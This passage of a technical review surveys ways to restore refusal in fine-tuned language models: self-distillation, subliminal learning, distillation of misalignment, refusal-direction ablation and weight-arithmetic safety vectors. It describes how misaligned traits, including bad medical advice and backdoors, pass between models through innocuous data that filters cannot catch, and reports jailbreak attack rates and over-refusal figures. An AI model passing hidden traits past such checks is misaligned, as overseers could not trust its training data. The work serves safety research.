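They didn't measure the alignment residual because they consider it negligible given the "strong representational power" of language models. But a model can be able to imitate its training data and still fail to do so, and the unsafe answers that WildGuard found suggest that Llama 3 doesn't always respond as its safety training intended. For OLMo 2, they could have used the model's average log loss on the original answers as an upper limit on the residual, since that loss is never smaller than the divergence.

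The formula also describes the wrong data. Its answers come from $P_\theta$, the model responding in its usual way, and the MAUVE comparison used those unrevised answers too. The unrevised answers left Llama 3 at 5.91%. The revised answers, which brought it to 0.58%, deliberately depart from the model's usual behaviour, so their success can't be evidence that a faithful copy of the original data is enough.

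OLMo 2 allows the most direct comparison between synthetic and original safety data. Its synthetic data gave 0.50% unsafe responses and its original data gave 0.60%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points for the original, even though two of the four test sets come from the same sources as the original data, which gave it an advantage. Here the unrevised examples also did well, at 0.55%. But fine-tuning with no safety data raised the rate only to 0.95%, so there was little damage for either dataset to prevent. This suggests synthetic data is a reasonable substitute on a model that was already very safe, but it is weak evidence about models like Mistral.

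Fang and colleagues added the safety examples during fine-tuning to keep the model from losing refusal. They didn't try to restore refusal after it had been lost, which is what the medical company needs to do. The company could have the original Llama chat model write the examples and then fine-tune the damaged medical model on them. This seems likely to help, but GR-SAP's figures don't show how much. The company would still need the outside filter model and the list of keywords, which amounts to a short human description of what counts as harmful.

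### The same model as teacher and student

Written examples teach every word of an answer equally, although only a few words decide whether it is a refusal. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, dispensed with them. In their method, OPSA, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that receives an extra instruction. Before a harmful request the teacher reads that its "only allowed action is to refuse", and before a harmless one that it must answer helpfully. The student sees only the request and writes an answer $y$. At each token, the loss compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's:

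$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( p_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \big).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the student, $p_0$ is the frozen copy that acts as the teacher, and $c$ is the instruction. In practice, Fu and colleagues averaged this divergence with the one in the opposite direction. If the student is about to begin answering a harmful request with "Sure", the teacher, which has the instruction in its prompt, gives most of its probability to a refusal, and training moves the student towards that. Where the instruction changes nothing, the loss is zero. On 500 harmful requests, the divergence between the instructed teacher and the untrained student was highest in the first ten tokens and had faded by about the thirtieth. After training, the student refuses harmful requests without the instruction.

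OPSA needs requests labeled as harmful or harmless, but it doesn't need written answers. Fu and colleagues used 40,000 requests from SafeChain, a public dataset. They tested five reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Two of these are DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which were made by distillation and answered most of the harmful requests before the repair. These experiments are therefore closer to the company's problem than the GR-SAP experiments were. The comparison method, ThinkSafe, also instructs the model to write refusals, but it keeps the safe ones and fine-tunes the model on them as ordinary text.

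| Model | Harmful responses: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Over-refusal: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 19.0% | 15.4% | 1.7% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% | 42.0% | 32.3% | 0.7% | 13.9% | 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 0.3% | 8.0% | 4.1% |

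Both methods restored a great deal of refusal but also made the models refuse more harmless requests. OPSA usually balanced the two better. It also harmed reasoning less. Qwen3-0.6B's average score on maths, science and programming tests fell from 51.7% to 48.0% with OPSA and to 44.3% with ThinkSafe. Training on safe answers from a larger outside model did far worse than either method, and it raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses to 34.0%.

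The choice of instruction mattered a good deal. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidates and measured each one's *teacher flip rate*, the share of harmful requests on which adding the instruction turned an unsafe response into a safe one. Among the three instructions they used in training, a higher flip rate always went with a safer student. Their detailed results show that over-refusal increased too, although they report no such increase. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, refusals of one set of harmless requests rose from 0.3% with the weakest instruction to 23.5% with the strongest. They measured flip rates on HarmBench, one of the three sets they later used to test for harmful responses, so the averages in the table may be a little too favourable.

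A company with few harmful requests could still use the method. Trained on 96 harmful requests and between 96 and 960 harmless ones, Qwen3-1.7B reached an average combined safety score of 88.4 out of 100, compared with 70.4 before training and 92.9 with all 40,000 requests. The score accounts for both harmful responses and over-refusal. The model could presumably generate the requests itself, using keywords for the harmful ones and the empty template for the harmless ones, although Fu and colleagues took theirs from the public dataset.

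When the damaged model is its own teacher, an instruction to refuse can only bring out refusals that the model can still produce. Fu and colleagues expect smaller gains where earlier training has overwritten more of that ability. The medical company has a better teacher in the original chat model. Using it would turn the method into ordinary on-policy distillation and might make the instruction unnecessary.

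### Training on the few tokens that matter

*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) identifies two sources of waste in this procedure. One is that the teacher loses influence as an unsafe answer grows. When the student began an answer to a harmful request and the instructed teacher finished it, the result was safe less often as the student's part got longer. The teacher's guidance on the later tokens of a long harmful answer is therefore of little use, so *EOPSA* stops the student's answers early. Training uses the longest of three limits (128, 256 and 1,024 tokens) at which the teacher can still bring at least 75% of the answers to a safe ending. In the experiment, the limit began at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 after 50 training steps, once the student's own openings had become safer.

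They also found that much of the difference between teacher and student is unrelated to safety. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence, and more than half of the divergence on those tokens came from differences such as punctuation and style. EOPSA therefore compares each model's most likely next token. If the student would continue with "First" and the teacher with "But", the teacher is turning away from the request, and the student trains on that token. If both would write the same word, or the difference is only grammatical, EOPSA ignores the token. A language model prepares the lists of relevant words in advance for each model family.

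On Qwen3-1.7B this left about 7 tokens per response to train on, compared with roughly 800 for OPSA. The model handled 91.2% of harmful requests safely, up from 88.7% with OPSA, and over-refusal fell from 10.6% to 6.2%. On a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, safety also improved, from 93.4% to 96.1%, but over-refusal rose from 12.6% to 14.6%. Before any safety training, that model refused only 1.4% of the harmless requests.

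The choice of tokens matters more than their number. When Liu and colleagues trained the smaller model on a random 2% of the tokens, it handled 80.4% of harmful requests safely. Picking the 2% with the largest divergence raised this to 85.3%, and using the word lists raised it to 90.0%. This is a reason for caution about methods that search for disagreement between teacher and student, because the largest disagreements are often about style.

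These methods differ in how well they protect against deliberate attacks. Liu and colleagues ran the automated GCG attack on Qwen3-4B with 100 harmful requests. The untreated model withstood 79 of the attacks. After OPSA it withstood only 63, although OPSA had made it much safer on plain requests. It withstood 88 after ThinkSafe and 83 after EOPSA. Despite its small token count, EOPSA still needs outside help: harmful requests to train on, others from which to build the word lists, and a safety judge to decide when the teacher has rescued an answer.

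## Distilling on prompts that have nothing to do with safety

The methods in the previous section all train on harmful requests, which must come from either the aligned model or a public dataset. Harmless prompts are much easier to collect. The medical company could take maths problems from a textbook, or keep the 99% of self-generated conversations that a filter model considers safe. An aligned model answers such prompts, so its answers contain no examples of refusal. Training a student on them may still transfer some of the teacher's tendency to refuse, because a student that learns to imitate a teacher on one subject sometimes acquires other traits that never appear in the training text. This effect is known as *subliminal learning*.

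Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats their best-known experiment. The teacher is a chat model with an added instruction to love cats. It continues short lists of three-digit numbers, and a program discards any answer that contains anything else. The student is the same chat model without the instruction. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of these lists, it names the cat more often when asked for its favourite animal, although no list mentioned animals.

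If refusal spreads in the same way, the company could repair its model without any safety data, using only harmless prompts and the original chat model.

### Why an unrelated prompt can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues offered an explanation for models that share starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) gives a version of it. The student has the starting weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher has $\theta_T = \theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a slight change made by the teacher's maker. Both models receive an input $x$, and the student takes one small gradient step that brings its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

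A language model first calculates a raw score for every token and then converts the scores into probabilities. Let $d_v$ be the teacher's score for token $v$ minus the student's. Because the two models are close, $d \approx J_x \Delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how much each score changes when each weight changes. A gradient step on the KL loss, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

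$$\delta = \eta\, J_x^{\top} (p_T - p_S).$$

To find out whether this step points towards the teacher, take its inner product with $\Delta$, the direction from the student to the teacher:

$$\delta \cdot \Delta \approx \eta \sum_v \big(p_T(v) - p_S(v)\big)\, d_v \;\approx\; \eta\, \mathrm{Var}_{v \sim p_S}(d_v) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The last expression is the variance of the score differences across tokens, weighted by the student's probabilities. A variance is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's scores differ from the student's by the same amount for every token. In that case the two models assign identical probabilities and the student doesn't move. The change in the squared distance between student and teacher is

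$$\lVert \theta_0 + \delta - \theta_T \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta_0 - \theta_T \rVert^2 = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 - 2\,\delta \cdot \Delta.$$

With a small enough learning rate, the second term outweighs the first, because $\lVert \delta \rVert^2$ shrinks with the square of $\eta$. The step therefore brings the student closer to the teacher or leaves it where it was. The argument doesn't depend on what $x$ is about. The result also holds for a sum over many tokens and prompts, and for the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

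The guarantee covers only the distance between weights, but the company cares about behaviour. Hatami and colleagues estimate the change in a trait by multiplying $\delta$ by the trait's own gradient. The part of $\delta$ along $\Delta$ pushes the trait towards the teacher's level, while the rest can push it either way. More training data helps only as long as later examples also produce steps towards the teacher.

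### A model with two weights

A simple example is a model that outputs a single number, $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The student starts with weights $(0,0)$ and the teacher has $(1,1)$. The trait of interest is the output on the input $(1,1)$, which is 2 for the teacher and initially 0 for the student. Training minimises the squared difference between their outputs.

Suppose the only training input is $(1,0)$, for which the teacher outputs 1. Only the first weight affects the output on this input, so training moves the student's weights to $(1,0)$. The student now outputs 1 on $(1,1)$, half the teacher's output, although it never trained on that input. The distance between the student's weights and the teacher's has fallen from about 1.41 to 1.

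If the training input is $(1,-1)$ instead, the teacher outputs $1 - 1 = 0$, and so does the student. There is no error to correct, so none of the trait transfers. The teacher differs from the student in both weights, but the two differences cancel on this input.

The example also shows that a shorter distance doesn't guarantee better behaviour. On the input $(-1,2)$ the teacher's response is 1. The student's response was 0 before it trained on $(1,0)$ and is $-1$ afterwards, so the student has moved away from the teacher on this input. Adding $(0,1)$ to the training inputs would fix this by bringing the student to $(1,1)$. A varied set of prompts is therefore safer than a narrow one.

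In this linear model, a small step towards the teacher's output can't move the student's weights further from the teacher's, wherever they start. Real networks aren't linear, and the matrix $J_x$ changes as the weights change, so it predicts the teacher's behaviour well only if the teacher's weights are close to the student's. If the two models don't share starting weights, moving their weights closer together also may not make them behave more alike. The medical company has an advantage on both counts because its model descends directly from the chat model it would use as the teacher.

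### The dispute over conditions

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a by-product of LoRA. They varied the *rank* of the LoRA addition, which limits how many independent changes it can make to each weight matrix. As the rank increased, transfer rose and then fell, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer was strongest at rank 8 for a preference for cats and at rank 64 for a preference for eagles.

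They also found that the effect depended on the system prompt, the text an operator places before a conversation. A Qwen student trained with the default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals when that prompt was present. Without it, the figure was 12.9%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. A repair with the same dependence would fail once someone changed the system prompt.

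Other experiments make LoRA look less essential. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) replaced the teacher's instruction with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the teacher's internal activations to make the chosen answer more likely. With this stronger teacher, traits transferred even when all the student's weights were trained. Traits also transferred under plain gradient descent, although Blank and colleagues had reported that the effect needs an adaptive optimiser (one that scales the step for each weight separately). Morgulis and Hewitt also cite Feng, who found transfer at every LoRA rank after tuning the learning rate and amount of data for each.

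Failures to find the effect are weak evidence that it can't occur. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 30,000 lists and tuned settings, and their student models chose the teacher's animal almost every time (*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*).

Hadley and Gultepe argue that teacher and student must share starting weights, because the numbers reflect accidental connections in the weights and have no meaningful link to the animal. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the signal depended on meaning, noise should have weakened it. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This is good evidence that accidental structure helps to carry the trait. But every student started with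 the same weights as its teacher, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when they differ.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested that directly on base models, which have had no post-training, from the Pythia and OLMo families. These families include versions that differ in their random starting weights, their pretraining text or the order of that text. They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal and trained students on number lists the teacher generated. They then counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any of the control students, which had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

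| Teacher and student (Pythia, except the last row) | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
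| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row is far above chance, so shared starting weights aren't necessary. They helped a great deal in Pythia, but in OLMo, models that shared only their starting weights gained slightly less than models that shared only their pretraining text (2.1 against 3.4 points). The typical gain across different models is smaller than the table's medians, which leave out the students that didn't beat every control. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

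Tang and colleagues found transfer under on-policy distillation too, in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The student wrote text that didn't mention the teacher's preferred animal, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. Those probabilities can reveal a preference directly, since a teacher that prefers bears gives the word "bear" a little more probability in many places. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, the researchers removed animal names from the loss. Transfer within one model fell sharply but didn't vanish, while almost none remained from the smaller Pythia model to a larger one. So between different models, much of the transfer that looks hidden may come from a direct signal in the teacher's probabilities that doesn't appear in the training text.

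The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, because they differ in how the teacher got its trait and in which models they paired.

| Experiment | Teacher and student | Source of the trait | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Same chat model | Instruction | Needs LoRA and a matching system prompt |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Same chat model | Steering vector | Needs neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser |
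| Hadley and Gultepe | Same chat model | Instruction or steering vector | Noise in shared weights strengthens transfer |
| Tang and colleagues | Same or different base models | Fine-tuning | Shared starting weights help but aren't necessary |

A weak trait, such as one from a single instruction, seems to transfer only under favourable settings, while a stronger one transfers more widely. The Pythia results are a reason for the medical company to use the original chat model as the teacher rather than another aligned model. Developers who have only an unrelated aligned model may do better with methods that work on weights or activations.

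A liking for bears is very different from refusal, but *Beyond Owls* (October 2026) reports that skills and a backdoor can also transfer through unrelated text. The paper describes the effect as sensitive to the setup.

### Three ways to pass on misalignment

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied a trait much closer to harmlessness. They made each teacher by fine-tuning an aligned chat model on 4,100 bad answers of one kind. In one medical advice example, a user who feels well asks about stopping an antidepressant, and the answer encourages it without mentioning a doctor. There were twelve kinds of teacher, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each student started as the original aligned model.

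The training prompts were harmless. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, wrote 240 of them on 29 topics such as cooking, travel and health, using the same four tasks. The researchers compared three ways of learning from the teacher, which they call *channels*. The losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuning}} &= -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T} \sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \\
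\mathcal{L}_{\text{off-policy}} &= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}} &= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S} \sum_t \big[\log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first two channels use answers the teacher wrote. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the student on the text alone, while off-policy distillation applies the standard KL loss at each token of it. On-policy distillation uses the student's own answers, but unlike in OPSA, the teacher provides only its probability for each token the student chose. If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, that token adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to the loss, and training tends to make the student less likely to write it.

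Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the teacher's answers for alignment and coherence, and the researchers trained the student only on those that scored at least 60 out of 100 on both. The final test used the usual misalignment rate, which counts only answers that score below 30 for alignment, so none of the student's training answers came close to counting as misaligned.

The fullest comparison used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four of the teachers, for medical and sports advice and critique. It also included a second set of prompts, 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers 83.3%.

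| Training method | Misaligned answers after training on broad prompts | Misaligned answers after training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On the broad prompts, off-policy distillation closed about 85% of the gap between the original model and the teacher. Across all twelve kinds of teacher, on-policy and off-policy distillation gave similar results on each of three models, and both transferred more than fine-tuning did. The on-policy result is more surprising because the student never saw any text written by the teacher.

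Maths prompts transferred much less. Off-policy distillation on them closed about a third of the gap, even though the students trained on six times as many answers and for twice as many steps. Askin and colleagues suggest that a maths solution has few places where a misaligned model would choose a different word. They cite Schrodi and colleagues, who found that subliminal learning depends on a small number of such places. In the two-weight example, maths prompts would be close to $(1,-1)$, where teacher and student nearly agree.

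The mathematics results are nevertheless the better evidence for subliminal learning. An answer about a relationship or a diet can lean slightly towards bad advice and still pass a filter, but it is hard to see how a correct solution to an equation could. In another experiment with 2,000 problems, the researchers replaced the teacher's answers with the dataset's own solutions and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities on that text. Transfer was only somewhat lower. Since the misaligned model had not written the text, its probabilities must have carried the trait.

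These figures compare the students with the untrained model but include no control group of students that learned mathematics from an aligned teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety by itself, so it could account for part of the rise from 6.7%.

### What the teacher decides and what the text decides

On-policy distillation might work simply by encouraging the bad answers that the student occasionally writes. To check, the researchers had Gemini score the student's answers during training and discarded the 15–20% that fell short of the same thresholds. The table shows average rates of misaligned answers after three passes through the prompts.

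| Model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.8% |

Filtering made practically no difference. A developer who reads every training answer and finds nothing wrong therefore can't conclude that the student is safe.

To separate the teacher's influence from the text's, Askin and colleagues had one misaligned model write the answers and another supply the probabilities. The next table shows the results for two medical versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one that had learned to give bad advice and another that had learned to write misleading summaries.

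| Model supplying the probabilities | Model writing the text | Misaligned medical advice | Misaligned medical summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | Bad advice | 85.8% | 18.0% |
| Bad advice | Misleading summaries | 80.8% | 15.5% |
| Misleading summaries | Bad advice | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Misleading summaries | Misleading summaries | 26.2% | 30.8% |

The student's pattern of bad answers follows the model that supplied the probabilities, largely regardless of which model wrote the text. With the same Qwen teacher supplying the probabilities each time, students gave misaligned answers 62.4% of the time after training on Qwen's text, 59.9% after training on OLMo's and 58.9% after training on Llama's.

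Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher sets the direction of the transfer and the data controls the amount. This broadly fits the derivation, where the teacher contributes $\Delta$ and the input contributes $J_x$, which determines how much of $\Delta$ affects the probabilities. But the choice of input can also affect which traits transfer, since the input $(1,0)$ in the two-weight example passed on only the first weight.

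### Bringing misaligned models back

If the teacher determines whether a student becomes more or less aligned, an aligned teacher should be able to reverse the damage. Askin and colleagues used the original aligned model as the teacher and trained the misaligned models on the same 240 broad prompts. All three channels brought the students back to roughly the original model's level.

They also tried 800 of the unsafe prompts and answers that had made the model misaligned, a much less promising set of examples. The aligned teacher supplied probabilities at each point in these bad answers, so the student learned what the teacher would have been more likely to write there. The figures are averages for students misaligned on medical and financial advice and critique.

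| Student | Misaligned answers before | After training on broad prompts | After training on unsafe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.3% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The recovery is nearly complete, whereas misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. Askin and colleagues suggest that a brief round of bad examples is easy to undo because the models' earlier safety training was extensive. They also suggest that the broad prompts may transfer good behaviour more effectively than bad.

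The broad prompts are a poor test of whether unrelated prompts can repair a model, because they include requests for advice on health, money, addiction and personal crises. An aligned teacher answers these well, so its answers demonstrate the behaviour that the student has lost, and the student needn't learn anything subliminally. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned misaligned models on good answers from just one of the twelve combinations of subject and task. In most cases the misalignment rate fell to almost zero, whichever combination they chose. Training on good advice about sport can apparently correct a model's bad advice about medicine, but it still gives the model examples of good advice.

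Maths problems would be a cleaner test of realignment, but Askin and colleagues used them only to pass on misalignment. Their realignment experiments used the broad prompts and the unsafe examples. The maths results make it plausible that an aligned teacher could restore some alignment through maths problems alone. The company can't tell from them how much, because the near-complete recovery comes from prompts that teach good advice openly.

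The students were also unusually easy to repair. Each was a copy of a safety-trained model, fine-tuned with LoRA in a single pass over 4,100 bad examples. Training of this kind may hide safe behaviour without erasing it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples weakened refusal, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the model's response with "I'm sorry" also restored a good deal of refusal, although those words contain no information about which requests are harmful.

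If the student still has most of what it needs, successful distillation may reactivate its old safety training and transfer very little from the teacher. That would be enough for the medical company, but it would not help someone who wants to add refusal to a base model that never had it. Distilling on harmless prompts is also less attractive when so few safety examples are needed, because a company that can write 50 harmful requests and have its aligned model answer them can train the student on those answers directly.

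Finally, these experiments measured misaligned answers, not refusal. The test questions were ordinary requests for advice, tutoring, critique or summaries, and the calculation leaves out any response the judge marks as a refusal. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 requests and gives misaligned answers to 6 of the other 60. Its misalignment rate is 10%. If it also answered the 40 requests it had refused, and the judge accepted those answers, the rate would fall to 6%. The recovery from 75.3% to 0.4% therefore doesn't show that the student would decline a request for a poison.

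### Measuring refusal itself

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured a loss of refusal rather than a gain. They used the *refusal direction*, a direction in a model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and drives refusal. They calculated it by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. Subtracting a multiple of this direction from the activations while the model runs makes it refuse less, and larger multiples reduce refusal further.

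They weakened refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to five degrees and had each teacher answer harmless prompts drawn from a set of 1,000. The students started as the original models, with refusal intact, and trained on those answers as ordinary text. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests, leaving out the weakest setting.

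| Strength of the change | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

König and colleagues summarise each result as a *transfer ratio*: the student's rise above the control student, divided by the teacher's rise above its normal level. For Qwen at the strongest setting this is

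$$\tau = \frac{60 - 6}{92 - 4} \approx 0.61.$$

For Llama, the ratio stayed near zero until the teacher had lost almost all of its refusal, then reached 0.25 and 0.32. Training on harmless answers did little damage by itself in the control students. A change in refusal can therefore pass from teacher to student through answers to harmless prompts, at least when the change is a decrease and the two are copies of the same model.

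The experiment doesn't establish that the refusal direction itself passed from teacher to student. König and colleagues didn't test a random direction of the same size, so they can't rule out that students might lose some refusal after learning from any disturbed teacher. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs in the safety test were incoherent, which makes the 0.32 less reliable than the 0.25. The researchers also removed only broken answers from the training text. A teacher with weakened refusal may have given fewer warnings or agreed more eagerly even on harmless prompts, and the student could have learned that behaviour directly from the text.

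The local argument applies equally well in the opposite direction, when the teacher is aligned and the student has lost refusal. If a repair closed the same share of the gap as the strongest Qwen result, a model that answered 92% of harmful requests would still answer about 38%. The real figure could be lower, because old safety training may be easy to reactivate, or higher, because the teacher's and student's outputs differ less on maths problems.

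A direct test would be to distil the original chat model into the damaged medical model on maths problems, and count how many harmful requests the medical model answers before and after. It would need a control copy of the medical model, trained on the same problems with textbook solutions, to separate the teacher's influence from the effects of more fine-tuning. The test should also measure over-refusal.

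The medical company should also measure medical accuracy. The local argument applies equally to what fine-tuning damaged and what it was meant to teach. A step towards the original chat model brings the student closer to a model that refuses poisoning requests but lacks the extra medical training. The students in the realignment experiments had learned nothing worth keeping, so those experiments couldn't show this loss. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) proposes avoiding it with two teachers. The original aligned model teaches refusal, and the fine-tuned model, as it was before the repair, teaches the special task. The medical company would use Meta's chat model as the teacher for safety and its own model as the teacher for clinical knowledge.

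## Adding back the weight difference between aligned and unaligned checkpoints

Distillation moves the medical model towards all of the original chat model's behaviour. Weight arithmetic takes less compute and might be more selective. The company adds a safety vector to its model's weights without any training. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced this repair under the name RESTA. They built on *task arithmetic*, the finding by Ilharco and colleagues that adding the weight change from fine-tuning on a task makes a model better at that task, and subtracting it makes the model worse. The arithmetic requires models that share starting weights, so a company needs another method if its only aligned model is unrelated to the one it wants to repair.

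### Loss and repair as arithmetic

RESTA treats refusal as something that fine-tuning subtracts. Let $s$ be the safety vector and $t$ the weight change that would have taught the task without any harm. Fine-tuning then produces

$$\theta_{\text{tuned}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + t - \lambda s,$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of safety lost. The repair adds $\gamma$ times the safety vector:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma s = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + t - (\lambda - \gamma)\, s.$$

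If fine-tuning removed $\lambda = 0.8$ of the safety vector and the repair adds back $\gamma = 0.5$, the model is still 0.3 short. If the repair adds back $\gamma = 1$, the model ends up with 0.2 more than it had before fine-tuning.

The algebra is exact, but it's hard to use because nobody observes $\lambda$. Any weight change fits the first equation for any value of $\lambda$, since $t$ can absorb the difference. One could fix the value by requiring $t$ to be at right angles to $s$, which gives

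$$\lambda = -\frac{(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{aligned}}) \cdot s}{s \cdot s}.$$

Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't calculate it. They used $\gamma = 0.5$ throughout and noted that one could tune it for each task.

An overshoot of 0.2 would appear as over-refusal if $s$ only made the model readier to refuse. If $s$ also contains other changes, too much of it could damage the model's fluency or task skill instead. Bhardwaj and colleagues varied $\gamma$ on a model that they had fine-tuned on Chinese instructions. Task performance stayed close to its original level until about $\gamma = 1$, by which point the model was as safe as the chat model it came from. They didn't test harmless requests, so we don't know whether the model had begun to refuse those too. In one of their tests, a repaired model gave 0.65% unsafe answers against the original's 1.51%, but on 200 questions that is a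 difference of fewer than two answers.

### Results on Llama-2

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, programming, and school maths. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to three existing sets of harmful questions. After LoRA fine-tuning, an average of 18.6% of answers were unsafe, and RESTA lowered this to 5.1%. After full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, RESTA lowered the average from 9.2% to 1.5%, about the same as the original model's rate. The paper's results for individual tasks imply slightly higher averages for full fine-tuning, about 10.9% before RESTA and 2.0% with it, but the improvement is just as clear.

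On average, the repair lowered scores on the five tasks by less than one percentage point after LoRA fine-tuning and hardly at all after full fine-tuning.

RESTA did less well on CATQA, a set of 550 harmful questions that Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote. It reduced the unsafe share from 33.6% to 12.2% in the LoRA fine-tuning setting and from 22.2% to 4.3% in the full fine-tuning setting, compared with 2.2% for the original model. The vector also transferred only partly to other languages. On the Vietnamese version of the questions, it reduced the unsafe share in the full fine-tuning setting from 45.5% to 24.1%, still more than twice the original model's 10.2%.

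### Dropping and rescaling weight changes

The 5.1% figure includes a second step called DARE, short for "drop and rescale", which Yu and colleagues had developed for merging models. (The 1.5% figure is closer to the result without it.) DARE takes each number $x$ in the fine-tuning change and replaces it at random:

$$\tilde{x} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p, \\ x/(1-p) & \text{with probability } 1-p. \end{cases}$$

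Bhardwaj and colleagues used $p = 0.3$. A weight that fine-tuning had raised by 0.07 then has a 30% chance of returning to its old value and a 70% chance of ending up 0.10 above it, so the average rise is still $0.7 \times 0.10 = 0.07$. Each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of weights multiplied by their inputs, so the random errors largely cancel. Yu and colleagues could drop more than 90% of the changes this way and keep most of the task skill.

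By the same calculation, DARE alone shouldn't restore refusal, because on average it preserves the whole fine-tuning change, including the harmful part, $-\lambda s$. After LoRA fine-tuning, DARE alone lowered the share of unsafe responses on CATQA only from 33.6% to 31.5%. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that keeping fewer of the fine-tuning changes leaves the safety vector "more room" to act. Adding DARE to the vector lowered the average unsafe share on the three existing sets from 6.2% to 5.1% after LoRA fine-tuning but didn't lower it after full fine-tuning.

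### The data behind the safety vector

The weight difference between a base model and its chat model mixes helpfulness with refusal, so Bhardwaj and colleagues approximated an unaligned version of the chat model by training it further on a small set of harmful examples.

RESTA therefore still needs some safety data, though not the original alignment data. Once made, the vector works for any number of models derived from the same chat model, and the company needs harmful requests only to choose $\gamma$ and check the result. However, the company has to trust whoever supplies the vector. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) wanted to repeat the experiment in *SafeMERGE*, but the harmful examples behind the original vector were unavailable, so they had to build another from public data.

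### Keeping only part of the vector

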